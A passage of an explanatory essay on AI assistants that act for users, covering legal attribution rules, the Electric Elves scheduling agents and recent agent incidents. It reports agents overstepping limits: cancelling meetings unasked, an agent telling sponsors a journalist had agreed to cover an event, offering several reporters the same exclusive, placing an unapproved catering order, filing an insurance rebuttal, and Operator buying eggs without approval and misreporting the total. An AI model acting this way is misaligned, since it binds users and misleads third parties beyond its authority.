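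Article 7 determines whose act it is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing acts, for instance in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure governs. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who uses the system to perform such acts. A court can identify this person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The act can be the user's even if she didn't know about it, and she can't disown it solely because the outcome surprised her.

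Attribution only identifies the person behind the output. Other law determines the consequences, so the user can still plead mistake and bring a claim against the system's provider. The guide adds that Article 7 does not displace the law of agency. Article 10 addresses the kind of excuse Air Canada offered. Under it, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule of law merely because it used an automated system.

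Surprise matters under Article 8, which states may leave out. Where it applies, the other party can't rely on an act if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the act
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

The rule covers strange results from AI that works as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders. It doesn't cover a person's own typing errors, which another UN text addresses. The parties can agree to a different rule. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected act as one that the user would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, if she had known about it from the start.

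The second condition protects a seller who had no way of knowing. It also raises the problem from *Quoine* again, because the seller may be using software too. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind in such cases but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it.

### The European rules for a consumer's assistant

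Both texts apply to business and consumer dealings, although the UN model law gives way to consumer protection law. The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that works on legal reform, wrote rules specifically for consumers. It adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The 25 articles, like the Restatement, have no legal force of their own.

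The rules distinguish the contract by which a consumer obtains a digital assistant from the contract she then makes with a trader through it. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes the central provisions on each, including Article 6 on control before a purchase. Under that article, the supplier of the assistant must build in a confirmation model or an objection model, or allow consumers to opt out entirely. An objection model presumably lets the assistant go ahead unless the consumer says no. It interrupts her less than a confirmation model would, but someone on a plane or asleep may consent to a purchase without ever seeing the notice. It therefore suits a repeat order of printer paper better than a non-refundable holiday.

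Articles 12 and 15 address the hidden loyalties that worried Riedl and Desai. They cover conflicts of interest and the supplier's duty to warn users when it learns that a trading partner is problematic.

Under Article 22, the assistant's acts generally count as the consumer's, but the article limits this when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, whether through malfunction or overreach. A consumer can therefore argue that such a purchase was never hers, which is a stronger position than pleading mistake. The Institute's description of the article doesn't mention any requirement that the trader knew or should have known that something was wrong. The UN model law does have that requirement, and this difference determines who bears the loss when both sides are innocent.

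At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the rules were fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also doubted that treating assistants as tools departs from agency theory, since the rules have agent-like features. Her doubt is reasonable, because a limit based on reasonable expectations protects the consumer in roughly the way the limits of actual authority protect Dana. But the restaurant that dealt with Tom could claim its loss from him, while a trader who loses a sale under Article 22 will need the Model Rules' chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties to recover its loss.

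### One mistaken order under three sets of rules

Suppose Dana asks an AI assistant to order 12 wine glasses at about $4 each. The online shop sells them singly and in boxes of twelve. The assistant orders 12 boxes, which comes to 144 glasses and $576 instead of $48. The shop's software accepts the order within a second, and no human sees it until the parcels leave the warehouse.

Under the American Act, the two programs have formed a contract and the order is Dana's. If she had clicked on the wrong item herself and the shop had given her no chance to correct it, she could have sent the glasses back unused. But her assistant made the error, so she must rely on the general law of mistake, where much depends on whether the shop had reason to know of it. The shop also supplies caterers, so an order for 144 glasses is ordinary enough, and she will probably have to pay.

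The UN model law also attributes the order to Dana. If her country has enacted Article 8, she can argue that she could not reasonably have expected the assistant to order twelve times what she asked for, but she must also show that the shop should have realised this. Her case would be good if the assistant had written "12 glasses for Saturday's dinner" in the delivery notes, and poor if the shop saw only an address and a quantity. Her instruction to the assistant and a signed payment record would help to prove what she wanted, but not what the shop could see.

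Under the European Model Rules, Dana might have stopped the order beforehand. A confirmation reading "144 glasses, $576" would probably have been enough, though one reading "12 x wine glasses" would not. If the assistant ordered the boxes without her approval, she can argue under Article 22 that the purchase is not hers because it departs from what anyone would reasonably expect. If she approved the full order without reading it, that argument is much harder to make.

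| Rules | Whose order is it? | What Dana needs to show to escape it | Who probably bears the loss if the shop could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Act | Dana's | Mistake under general law | Dana |
| UN model law without Article 8 | Dana's | Mistake under national law | Usually Dana |
| UN model law with Article 8 | Dana's | That she could not have expected it and the shop should have known | Dana, unless other law helps her |
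| European Model Rules | Possibly not Dana's | That it departs from reasonable expectations | The shop, or the assistant's supplier |

An EU consumer has a simpler remedy for the glasses, because the Consumer Rights Directive lets her return most goods bought online within 14 days. That right doesn't cover catering or hotel rooms booked for a particular date, so the rules on attribution would matter much more if the assistant had booked a restaurant for 144 people.

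### What the European Union has taken up

The Institute had hoped for changes to EU law itself. *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law (2023)*, a set of slides on the project, includes a proposed addition to the Consumer Rights Directive that would give consumers a right to use digital assistants and forbid traders to design websites that block these assistants. The slides leave how to treat unexpected decisions as a "big question" for later work.

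The European Commission has so far leaned towards voluntary terms. Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads its unit for digital transition, praised the Model Rules at the webinar for adding legal certainty but warned that some provisions might go too far and hold back innovation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission eyes expert group for model terms in AI-powered contracts*, reported that the Commission was considering having a group of experts draft model terms, and that the people it consulted had urged caution about new binding rules.

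A planned Digital Fairness Act could still take up the subject. As of February 2026, the Commission's proposal was due in the fourth quarter of that year, according to CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026). CERRE, a think tank, lists digital contracts and subscriptions as one of its five topics for reform, but it wants the act to focus on filling gaps and simplifying existing law.

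Meanwhile, the Institute and UNCITRAL are working on contract terms that businesses can adopt without waiting for a statute. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft from May, expect legislation to take time because legislators have more urgent priorities. They offer three definitions of an unexpected outcome, and the choice could change who pays. If Dana ran a café and her assistant ordered the 144 glasses from a wholesaler, the order might be unexpected because it broke a limit in her contract with the wholesaler, because neither business could reasonably have expected it, or because it went beyond the settings Dana had given her assistant. Under the third definition, the wholesaler could bear the risk of a limit it had never seen, so a wholesaler who accepts that wording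 should ask Dana what her settings are.

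## Electric Elves: software that moved its users' meetings

The law mostly determines who pays after software has overstepped. Researchers at the University of Southern California worked on the earlier choice a program faces between acting for its user and asking. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group a software proxy called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Ten people used it heavily from June to December 2000. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how it worked and how it first went wrong.

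A Friday could delay or cancel a meeting, tell colleagues whether its user was coming, volunteer its user to give a research talk, and order lunch. It reached the user through a workstation, a Palm handheld or an early web-enabled phone. When one Friday moved a meeting, it notified the other Fridays, which notified their users. A colleague who heard that the meeting had moved to 3:15 would plan on that time, even if the person said to be running late didn't know about the change.

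### How the first version learned to act

The first version copied its users' past choices. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. A standard algorithm turned these records into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and built a second tree from those answers. It used the second tree to determine whether to ask the user and, if it didn't ask, used the first to choose an action.

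Early tests were promising, but when the second tree called for a question, Friday waited for the answer indefinitely. Colleagues turned up at the meeting room and wasted their time because the user hadn't replied. The researchers therefore added a time limit. After five minutes without an answer, Friday acted on its own. This improved matters until the system ran around the clock, when it produced four failures that the researchers record:

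- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, after another bad generalisation and another time-out.

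The obvious flaw in the time limit was that, after five minutes, Friday made the decisions that the second tree had identified as ones users wanted to make themselves. An employer who doesn't answer "Shall I cancel?" hasn't told her assistant to cancel. The 50 postponements had a different cause. Each followed a rule that Friday had learned correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

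### When asking is worth the interruption

A simple rule is that the assistant should ask when the chance of an error times the harm it would cause is greater than the harm of asking.

Suppose Dana is due to discuss her project with four colleagues at 3:00. She has skipped the last two of these meetings, and at 2:50 her assistant predicts that she will skip this one too, so it should cancel. The prediction has a 20% chance of being wrong. A wrong cancellation would waste 300 minutes of working time, an hour for each of the five people. Cancelling without asking would therefore lose an average of 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes. Answering a question would take Dana about 2 minutes, so the assistant should ask. It should cancel without asking only if the chance of error is below 2 in 300, or about 0.7%.

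*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a fuller version of the rule. Horvitz's prototype, LookOut, read the user's open email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Horvitz assigned a value to acting, asking and doing nothing, both when she wanted help and when she didn't. Comparing the expected values gives two probability thresholds. Below the lower one LookOut did nothing, between the two it asked, and above the higher one it opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should be surer before it opens one.

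If the user ignored LookOut's question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This was harmless because no colleague was waiting in a meeting room for the answer. As Scerri and colleagues point out, Horvitz's method doesn't allow for a late or missing reply, so it would need changing wherever delay causes problems for other people.

### A deadline and an unanswered question

Dana's four colleagues will be in the room from 3:00, and each minute without news will waste 4 minutes of their combined time. Electric Elves users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation and an hour to answer one on a Palm. Suppose Dana averages the same times at her desk and on her phone, that she is equally likely to reply in any minute, and that her silence is no evidence of whether she is coming. The assistant can also postpone the meeting to 3:30, which makes each colleague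 spend 3 minutes rearranging and leaves the question open for longer.

| What the assistant does at 2:50 | Expected cost with Dana at her desk | Expected cost with Dana on her phone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels without asking | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Asks, and waits as long as it takes | 5 minutes | 205 minutes |
| Asks, and cancels at 3:00 if she hasn't answered | 10 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Asks, postpones at 3:00 if she hasn't answered, and cancels at 3:30 if she still hasn't | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |

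Waiting as long as it takes is nearly the best plan when Dana is at her desk and by far the worst when she is on her phone. If she hasn't answered by 3:00, the expected further wait is five minutes if she is at her desk, and her colleagues lose 20 minutes between them. If she is on her phone, it is an hour, and they lose 240 minutes. The expected loss if the assistant guesses is 60 minutes, so it should keep waiting in the first case and stop in the second. The paper gives a similar general condition, that the software should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting exceeds the benefit of having the user decide.

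Postponing is the best plan in both columns, but only because it takes up little of the colleagues' time. If it took up more than about 24 minutes of their combined time, the assistant would do better to cancel at 3:00 when Dana is on her phone. No single time limit suits all these cases.

The last figure in the table is still flawed, because the calculation treats cancelling without Dana's consent only as a risk of guessing wrongly. With Dana on her phone, there is a 51% chance that 3:30 arrives without an answer and the assistant cancels in her name. The assistant could instead tell the colleagues that it hasn't been able to reach Dana and let them decide whether to stay, without cancelling on her behalf.

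### Planning the whole sequence

Scerri and colleagues call each of these plans a transfer-of-control strategy. It is a sequence, fixed in advance, that passes a decision between person and software and may change the arrangements with other people along the way. For the plan "ask, then act at time T if there is no answer", the expected value is:

∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [U − W(t)] dt + S · [A − W(T)]

P(t) describes how likely a reply is at time t, and S is the chance that no reply has come by time T. U is the value of the user's decision, A is the value of the software's decision, and W is the loss from keeping colleagues waiting. The first term covers cases where the user replies by then, and the second covers the rest.

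In their estimates for Electric Elves, the researchers assumed that the harm from waiting grows faster the longer the wait lasts. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking with a time limit scored 41.9. For a large meeting in which the user had a passive role and was away from the department, acting at once and asking with a time limit both scored 14.6, so asking brought no benefit.

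People move around during the day, so a plan made at 2:30 may be wrong by 2:50. The repaired Friday therefore used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of successive choices in which each result depends partly on chance and the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. For a meeting, Friday worked as follows:

1. It described the situation by the time left, the user's location, any reply from the user and how often the meeting had already moved. This gave 2,800 possible states for each meeting.
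2. In each state it could ask, wait, postpone, cancel, or announce that the user was or wasn't attending.
3. It estimated how likely each action was to lead to each next state, including the chance that the user would answer or walk to the meeting room in the next few minutes.
4. It scored the results. A decision by the user added to the score, as did a meeting that took place, especially with the user present. Keeping colleagues waiting, moving the meeting and sending the user a message all reduced it.
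5. It used a standard algorithm to find the action with the highest expected total score in every state, looking ahead to later steps.

One resulting policy was to ask the user, wait if there was no reply, and later postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. Looking ahead also prevented the string of 50 postponements, since one long delay scored better than many short ones. The researchers ruled out a fourth change of time by giving it an infinite penalty. A wrong cancellation carried such a high penalty that Friday would ask before cancelling.

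In tests of the model, Friday asked the user most often when moving a meeting would be moderately disruptive, not when it would be most disruptive. Friday could move a meeting with little risk when the disruption would be small, and could safely leave it in place when the disruption would be very large. Between these extremes, the right choice was uncertain enough to make asking worthwhile.

The designers chose the weights used in the scores, much as developers choose the rewards that train language models to ask at the right moment. Users could overrule the scores with constraints. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Another said that if colleagues had already heard whether the user was coming, Friday had to ask the user five minutes before the meeting. Such constraints resemble limits on a human agent's actual authority, because saving colleagues' time can never justify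 breaking them. They also protect people who have relied on an earlier message.

### How it worked in the office

The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. The group also chose speakers for its research talks by auction, in which each Friday's bid indicated whether its user was able and willing to speak. The software picked the speaker in five of seven auctions, and a person chose the speaker in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

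After the repair, the Fridays never repeated the four failures. Their remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the new method was safer than the decision trees, but the people who built it also evaluated it, and the users were their own research group. The model also relied on users' answers always being right, so its calculations would be wrong if someone promised to be there in 15 minutes and then took 40.

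The system caused problems that the scores didn't measure. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because Friday tracked their location and posted it on a web page. In *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on the project, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues counted privacy and office social norms among the main lessons.

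### What calendar assistants do now

Current calendar assistants rely more on standing authority than on calculations like Friday's. Microsoft's Copilot can accept, decline or follow meetings, where following means getting updates without blocking out the time. Microsoft (2026) announced these functions for release in April and May and requires users to switch them on. An earlier notice, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, gives a release window of late January to early March for automatic replies. According to Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot*, the user writes an instruction such as "Always accept meetings from my manager if my calendar is free" and approves it before Copilot saves it. Copilot can then accept meetings without asking about each one. A user who approved such an instruction months ago and forgot it might be as surprised by the acceptances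 as Koskela was.

Copilot can also move meetings, but only if the user has switched this on for the event or series. It moves only personal appointments and meetings with one other person, and only when the user accepts or schedules something else at the same time. It picks the nearest free time within the days and hours the user has marked as acceptable. It stops after five moves, on the assumption that the meeting is probably not a priority. It also stops if the other person declines, because a decline doesn't show whether they want a new time or no meeting at all.

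These limits keep the damage small, but they don't account for how a move affects the other person. According to Microsoft, that person receives an ordinary update, as if the user had changed the time personally. After three such updates, a colleague may reasonably conclude that the user doesn't want to meet. The two functions could also combine to cause harm. If Copilot's acceptance counts as the user's own, an instruction to accept everything from a manager could displace a colleague's meeting without the user deciding anything that day.

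Google's calendar tools mostly propose times and leave the choice to a person. Google's *Better time suggestions for meeting with your colleagues using Gemini* (2026) describes a function that suggests times to the organiser based on colleagues' working hours and existing appointments. If several guests decline, Google may show the organiser alternatives.

In Gmail, however, a proposal can become a meeting without another check by the user. Gemini suggests times for an email, and once a recipient picks one, every guest automatically receives an invitation, including people outside the company, according to Google's *Use help me schedule in Gmail to easily set up a meeting* (2026). The offer of times is the conditional commitment in Singh's model, so the user's last chance to check is before the email goes out. Undoing a change afterwards may not help much, because the user can undo Gemini's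 edit to an event but not the email guests have already received about it, according to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*.

### Asking first or reporting afterwards

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 students and professionals about assistants that act on their own initiative. In one scenario, an assistant books 15-minute review sessions for a language learner who has told it always to get confirmation first. On the second day, it proposes a session on ordering in a café and waits for a yes. On the fourth, it books a session on asking for directions and then reports the booking. Both bookings are correct and cause no conflicts. Participants imagined that they were the learner and rated their trust from 1 to 5.

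The survey used four such stories, each covering a week. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an assistant that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by an average of 1.27 when one that had ignored them began to comply. When an assistant complied, overstepped, then complied again, trust ended at 3.43, a point below where it began, even though participants rated the final act as highly appropriate.

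The drop in trust doesn't show that people generally want an assistant to ask first, because the learner had explicitly told it to. In another story, the user had told the assistant to go ahead, and participants lost trust when it kept asking. One "stopped trusting it" after two needless requests for approval.

Participants forgave unnecessary questions more readily than unauthorized actions. In one comparison, an assistant booked the review session without the required approval but with complete notes, while another asked first but left out one of three translations. Across comparisons like this, participants chose the assistant that asked but did incomplete work in 68.3% of cases. When the user had allowed the assistant to act alone, they chose one that did so but left work incomplete in only 15.0% of cases. In the rest, they preferred the assistant that asked an unnecessary question but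 completed the work.

These preferences may not carry over to meetings, because the study sessions involve only the learner. She can delete a session or take all evening to answer without inconveniencing anyone else. If the assistant were booking a tutor, she would have to cancel on the tutor to undo an unapproved session, and a slow answer could lose her the slot.

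## The Manchester party: replies and promises sent in someone's name

In spring 2026 an AI agent called Gaskell organised a free meetup in Manchester for people interested in OpenClaw, the assistant it ran on. It emailed real sponsors and reporters, who might act on what it told them. Semafor, which received one of these emails, reports that Gaskell worked in a team of seven agents and that three humans oversaw them. Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, told Semafor that he was still experimenting.

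The Guardian, whose journalist corresponded with Gaskell, reported that Gaskell had written to about two dozen possible sponsors and told them the journalist had agreed to cover the event. After the journalist mentioned food, Gaskell negotiated a catering order for £1,426.20. It had no payment card, so the people running it could stop the order.

Semafor reports that another agent on the team placed the order without approval and then lost its email access. Semafor's source was Gaskell, which may have misreported its own part. The caterer's position is the same either way, because both agents worked for the same three human principals. But the principals need to know which agent placed the order, since cutting off the wrong agent's email would not fix the problem.

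### What each message gave its reader reason to expect

OpenClaw Manchester (2026), the event's public page, reached the widest audience. It offered free entry on 1 April at a Motel One hotel, drinks from five o'clock and a programme of talks, including a keynote of 20 to 25 minutes. Guests could expect the event to take place, and speakers could expect their slots. The principals had presumably allowed this much, since a meetup needs an invitation. But the page credits the organising "entirely" to Gaskell and names no human organiser, so if the event had not taken place, guests would not have known whom to hold responsible. Readers could also infer from that credit that Gaskell had the power to decide whatever the event required.

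The letters to sponsors were also an ordinary part of the job, apart from the line about the Guardian. A company that read that line could expect the event it sponsored to get national press coverage. Only the journalist could provide that coverage, and Gaskell didn't work for the journalist. If the journalist had not agreed, the claim was false when Gaskell sent it, and the principals could not make it true themselves. An instruction to find sponsors would not have authorised the claim, because nobody needs to invent press coverage to ask for money. The claim also put the journalist in an awkward position, since a disappointed sponsor might ask why no article had appeared.

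Gaskell offered Semafor's reporter an "exclusive", which in journalism means that no other outlet will get the story first. When the reporter asked, it turned out that others had received the same offer. Each reporter had reason to expect the event's organisers to hold the story back from everyone else. Gaskell could keep that commitment to one reporter at most, so the others risked spending a morning on a story a competitor already had. Nothing suggests that the principals had approved the offer, and it is hard to see how permission to contact the press could include permission to promise several reporters the same exclusive.

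The reporter then asked for a list of the other journalists. Gaskell refused, replying that "media lists are not something we share externally". The refusal gave the reporter, and anyone else who had written to Gaskell, reason to think that someone was keeping their correspondence private. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell supplied the names and some of the emails. According to Nazir, the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation. By writing "we", Gaskell had therefore presented as a shared policy something the agents could not reliably follow, whether or not the principals had ever adopted it.

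If Gaskell told the journalist there would be food, the journalist could reasonably arrive without having eaten. Other guests had no such expectation, because the public page mentioned only drinks. The caterer had more at stake. Someone who negotiates a price to the last twenty pence looks like a customer, so the caterer might start buying ingredients or turn down other work for that evening. It would expect the people behind the event to pay, but according to Semafor they had not approved the order.

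The lack of a card protected the principals' money but didn't prevent a commitment, because a caterer can accept an order by email and send the invoice later. Whether such an order would legally bind the principals depends largely on apparent authority. The public page presented Gaskell as the organiser, so it might help the caterer's case if the principals had approved it. How much the caterer loses depends mostly on when the principals step in. It loses little if they cancel before it has bought anything, but by the morning of the party the food is already in its kitchen.

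### Whether an assistant can promise for someone who doesn't know

Philosophers who disagree about why promises bind also disagree about whether the caterer or the journalist received one. On Scanlon's account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a promise is a deliberate assurance, so principals who had never heard of the food did not promise it, just as the Lees' guest did not promise dessert. If they had told Gaskell to tell everyone there would be food, they would have made the promise even though they never saw the email to the journalist.

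Scanlon also describes duties that don't depend on a promise. People must take care not to lead others into false expectations that are likely to cause them significant loss. Anyone who carelessly creates such an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning can be enough, or compensation if the warning comes too late. A promisor, however, usually can't get out of a promise just by warning that she will break it. Scanlon was writing about people who mislead others themselves, but these duties seem to extend naturally to people who let a program write to strangers in their name without checking what it tells them.

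Joseph Raz and David Owens treat promising as a power that belongs to the promisor. For Raz, to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very act. Owens argues in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) that a promise gives the other person authority over what the promisor does, and that people have an interest in this authority even when they don't need to know what will happen.

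On this view, an assistant cannot promise its principal's conduct without her permission, just as a stranger cannot give away her bicycle. She can give it permission to make promises for her, as someone does by signing a power of attorney. Any promise it makes within the limits she sets is then fully hers, even if she hears about it a week later. If she gave no such permission, the email about the food gave the journalist no authority over her, so she has no promise to keep and doesn't need the journalist to release her from one.

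There is still a case for protecting the reader. Raz's essay on contract, *Promises in Morality and Law* (1982), argued that the law should protect people who rely on the practice of making binding undertakings, by compensating them for harm caused by its use or abuse. An assistant that sends promises nobody authorised is a plausible example of abuse, though not one Raz had in mind.

Suppose the caterer had spent £300 on ingredients by the time the principals cancelled, and could not use them elsewhere. Under both views, the principals should pay the £300 if they were careless in letting an agent order food unchecked. They would not have to buy the whole £1,426.20 meal under either view. If they had told Gaskell to place the order, both views would make it binding unless the caterer released them. The journalist needs only a message saying that there will be no food, and an apology if the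 message arrives too late. The sponsors should get a correction, and any that signed up because of the claim about the Guardian should be free to withdraw.

Owens's and Scanlon's views differ when the recipient doesn't believe the promise. Suppose the principals had authorised Gaskell to promise a sponsor a five-minute talk, and the sponsor, having dealt with AI agents before, doubted it would get one. On Owens's view, the sponsor can still insist on the talk. Scanlon's account has more trouble explaining why, since the promise gave the sponsor no assurance. Owens's view seems more plausible here, because if an authorised promise bound only as far as people trusted the sender, a principal could reduce what she owed by using an assistant with a reputation for being wrong.

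For unauthorised promises, the reader's expectations are the better guide. The caterer could not see what the principals had told Gaskell, so a rule based only on those private instructions would leave the caterer unsure about every order. If Gaskell introduced itself as an AI agent, as it did to Semafor, the caterer had reason to check a large order with a human before buying ingredients. That reason is weaker when the event's page credits the agent with organising everything and lists no human to ask.

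Principals who learn of a message and say nothing can no longer claim they didn't know. On Scanlon's account, they are knowingly leaving someone with a false expectation. On the power view, their silence is still not a promise, but they can make one by writing "yes, there will be food", which has an effect similar to legal ratification. On both views, they should answer as soon as they find out, while the caterer can still take other work.

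### The dating profiles and the insurer

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student and startup founder in California, had a much vaguer plan than Gaskell's principals, who had set out to hold an event. He wanted to see what his OpenClaw agent could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. According to *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, the agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. The profile described him as someone who would build you a custom AI tool and then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights.

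Luo told AFP that he was looking for love but that the profile didn't show who he really was. His instruction arguably covered MoltMatch, since it is a platform. But joining a site where agents chat commits a user to very little, while a dating profile signals to strangers that he would like to meet them. Luo had no matches at the time of the report. If he had matched with anyone, he would have owed them a prompt explanation that he had not written the profile or chosen them, though not a date. If the agent had kept flirting on his behalf, that explanation would have become harder to give with each day.

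The site's third most wanted profile, "June Wu", had nine matches. Its photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She told AFP that she felt "very vulnerable" and wanted the profile taken down. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, an AI-generated summary, blames the agent for using the photographs. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought it likely that a human had connected an agent to a fake account on X that used Chong's photographs. His explanation is more convincing, because agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip.

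Chong owes the nine matches nothing on any view of promising, because she gave them no assurances, authorised nobody to speak for her and was not careless. Luo, by contrast, would have to put things right with anyone his agent misled, because he started it. The difference matters for assistants that write about other people, since a principal can authorise an assistant to make promises only on her own behalf. Gaskell, for example, told sponsors what the Guardian's journalist had agreed to do.

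In the other case, an OpenClaw agent got its user into an argument with an insurance company. Ferraro (2025), in *Is OpenClaw Safe?*, a post on the blog of a company that sells virtual payment cards, attributes this to the agent misinterpreting a response. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries that cites the post, adds that the agent escalated the dispute and the insurer reopened its investigation. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from UNU Campus Computing Centre, describes what appears to be the same agent filing a legal rebuttal to a denied claim without being asked. These accounts are each about a sentence long and don't name the user, so they are weak evidence of exactly what happened.

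Sending the insurer a legal rebuttal was overreach if the user had not asked for it, even though they may have wanted the investigation reopened. It could also have gone badly. An insurer can expect the policyholder to stand by the facts in a legal rebuttal and answer questions about them. If the agent got a date or a repair bill wrong, the user may have to explain a false statement in their own claim. They may also have wanted to accept the decision and stay on good terms with the company. Once the letter has gone, they can withdraw the complaint, but the insurer will still know what it said.

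Li also imagines the opposite mistake. An agent that writes for an insurance company's claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The claimant could accept it before anyone notices.

### Reading a draft before it goes out

An obvious safeguard is for the principal to read each message before the assistant sends it. Reading two dozen letters to sponsors would take perhaps half an hour. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested how well people do this kind of review. They gave each of 300 US adults one of six tasks, such as answering a message from their mother or posting about a trip on Facebook. Participants wrote their own version, then read one by an AI agent with access to the same notes, calendar entries or messages. They could prefer their own, prefer the agent's or say that both looked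 good.

The researchers had marked certain items as sensitive and picked agent versions that gave away all of them. They didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen. They then listed the items, asked participants how harmful disclosing each one would be, and used each person's ratings to decide what counted as a harmful disclosure.

| Task | What the agent's version gave away | Share of harmful information in people's own drafts |
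|---|---|---|
| Updating colleagues on Slack | The user's money troubles | 42% |
| Posting about a trip on Facebook | Detailed travel plans | 23.3% |
| Helping a friend with a job opening | Another candidate's traumatic experience | 3% |
| Posting as a therapist on Facebook | A patient's recovery | 21% |
| Answering a mother's question about work | Confidential work information | 3% |
| Posting book news as an editor | Inside information about a release | 2% |

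On average, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the information they later rated as harmful. The versions they chose disclosed 38.4% if the agent's version counts as chosen only when they clearly preferred it, and 55.0% if it also counts when they answered "both look good". Zhang and colleagues justify the second count by arguing that a user with no objection would let the agent's version go out. 48% of participants preferred the agent's version or thought both were good.

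Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's version and gave privacy as a reason. Others rejected it because it didn't sound like them, so the information stayed private by luck. In a group of 64 people who accepted the agent's version and later recognised the harm, more than half had praised its extra detail, which could be the same information they would not have wanted to send.

The result doesn't show how often assistants leak information, because the researchers chose versions that did. It also comes from models of 2024 or earlier. Better writing could make the problem worse, since some people avoided a leak only because they disliked the agent's style. Having to write a draft first probably made participants more careful than a busy user would be. But they were choosing between messages in a survey and had nothing to lose by choosing badly.

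Promises may be easier to spot than the disclosures Zhang and colleagues tested. "I'll bring dessert" gives the user something to do on Thursday, while a sentence about a job candidate's past requires no immediate action from her. But a promise can also look like a helpful detail. Someone checking whether an email to a journalist is polite could miss "we'll have food for you", especially if she doesn't know that another agent is about to order £1,426.20 worth of food.

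An assistant could therefore list the commitments in a draft separately, with the cost of each and who has to keep it. The study gives some support for this, since the share of participants who raised privacy concerns rose from 15.3% before they saw the agent's version to 36.7% after they had read it and gone through the list of sensitive items. But the researchers had by then told them what to look for, so a list might do less in everyday use.

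A list would work better for promises than for false statements. The principal can tell from the draft alone that it offers food, and she knows whether she wants to pay for it. To catch the line about the Guardian, she would have to look up what the journalist had written.

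## Operator's eggs: asking before every purchase

The people behind the Manchester party could stop the catering order because Gaskell had no payment card. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, could use several. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", and it bought some. Fowler describes the purchase in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* (2025) dates it to 7 February.

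Operator needed Fowler's logins to search the grocery delivery services. The logins also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there, which he didn't think about at the time. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on the site Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

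The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery ($7.99), service fees ($4), a priority fee ($3), a tip ($3) and a bag (25 cents) brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

Fowler had authorised a search and allowed Operator to put extra eggs in a cart, but a customer doesn't owe a shop for items in a cart. The saved cards made the purchase possible, but Fowler had not authorised it. Instacart could not see what he had authorised. It received an order from his own account with a valid card, and someone delivered the eggs to his door.

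### The safeguard that failed

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) had said the agent should ask for approval before completing any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Two other safeguards might have helped but did not apply. Operator was meant to hand the browser to the user whenever a site needed payment details, but the card was already saved, so there were none to enter. It also required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email and banking, but it carried on after Fowler left, so Instacart was evidently not one of those sites.

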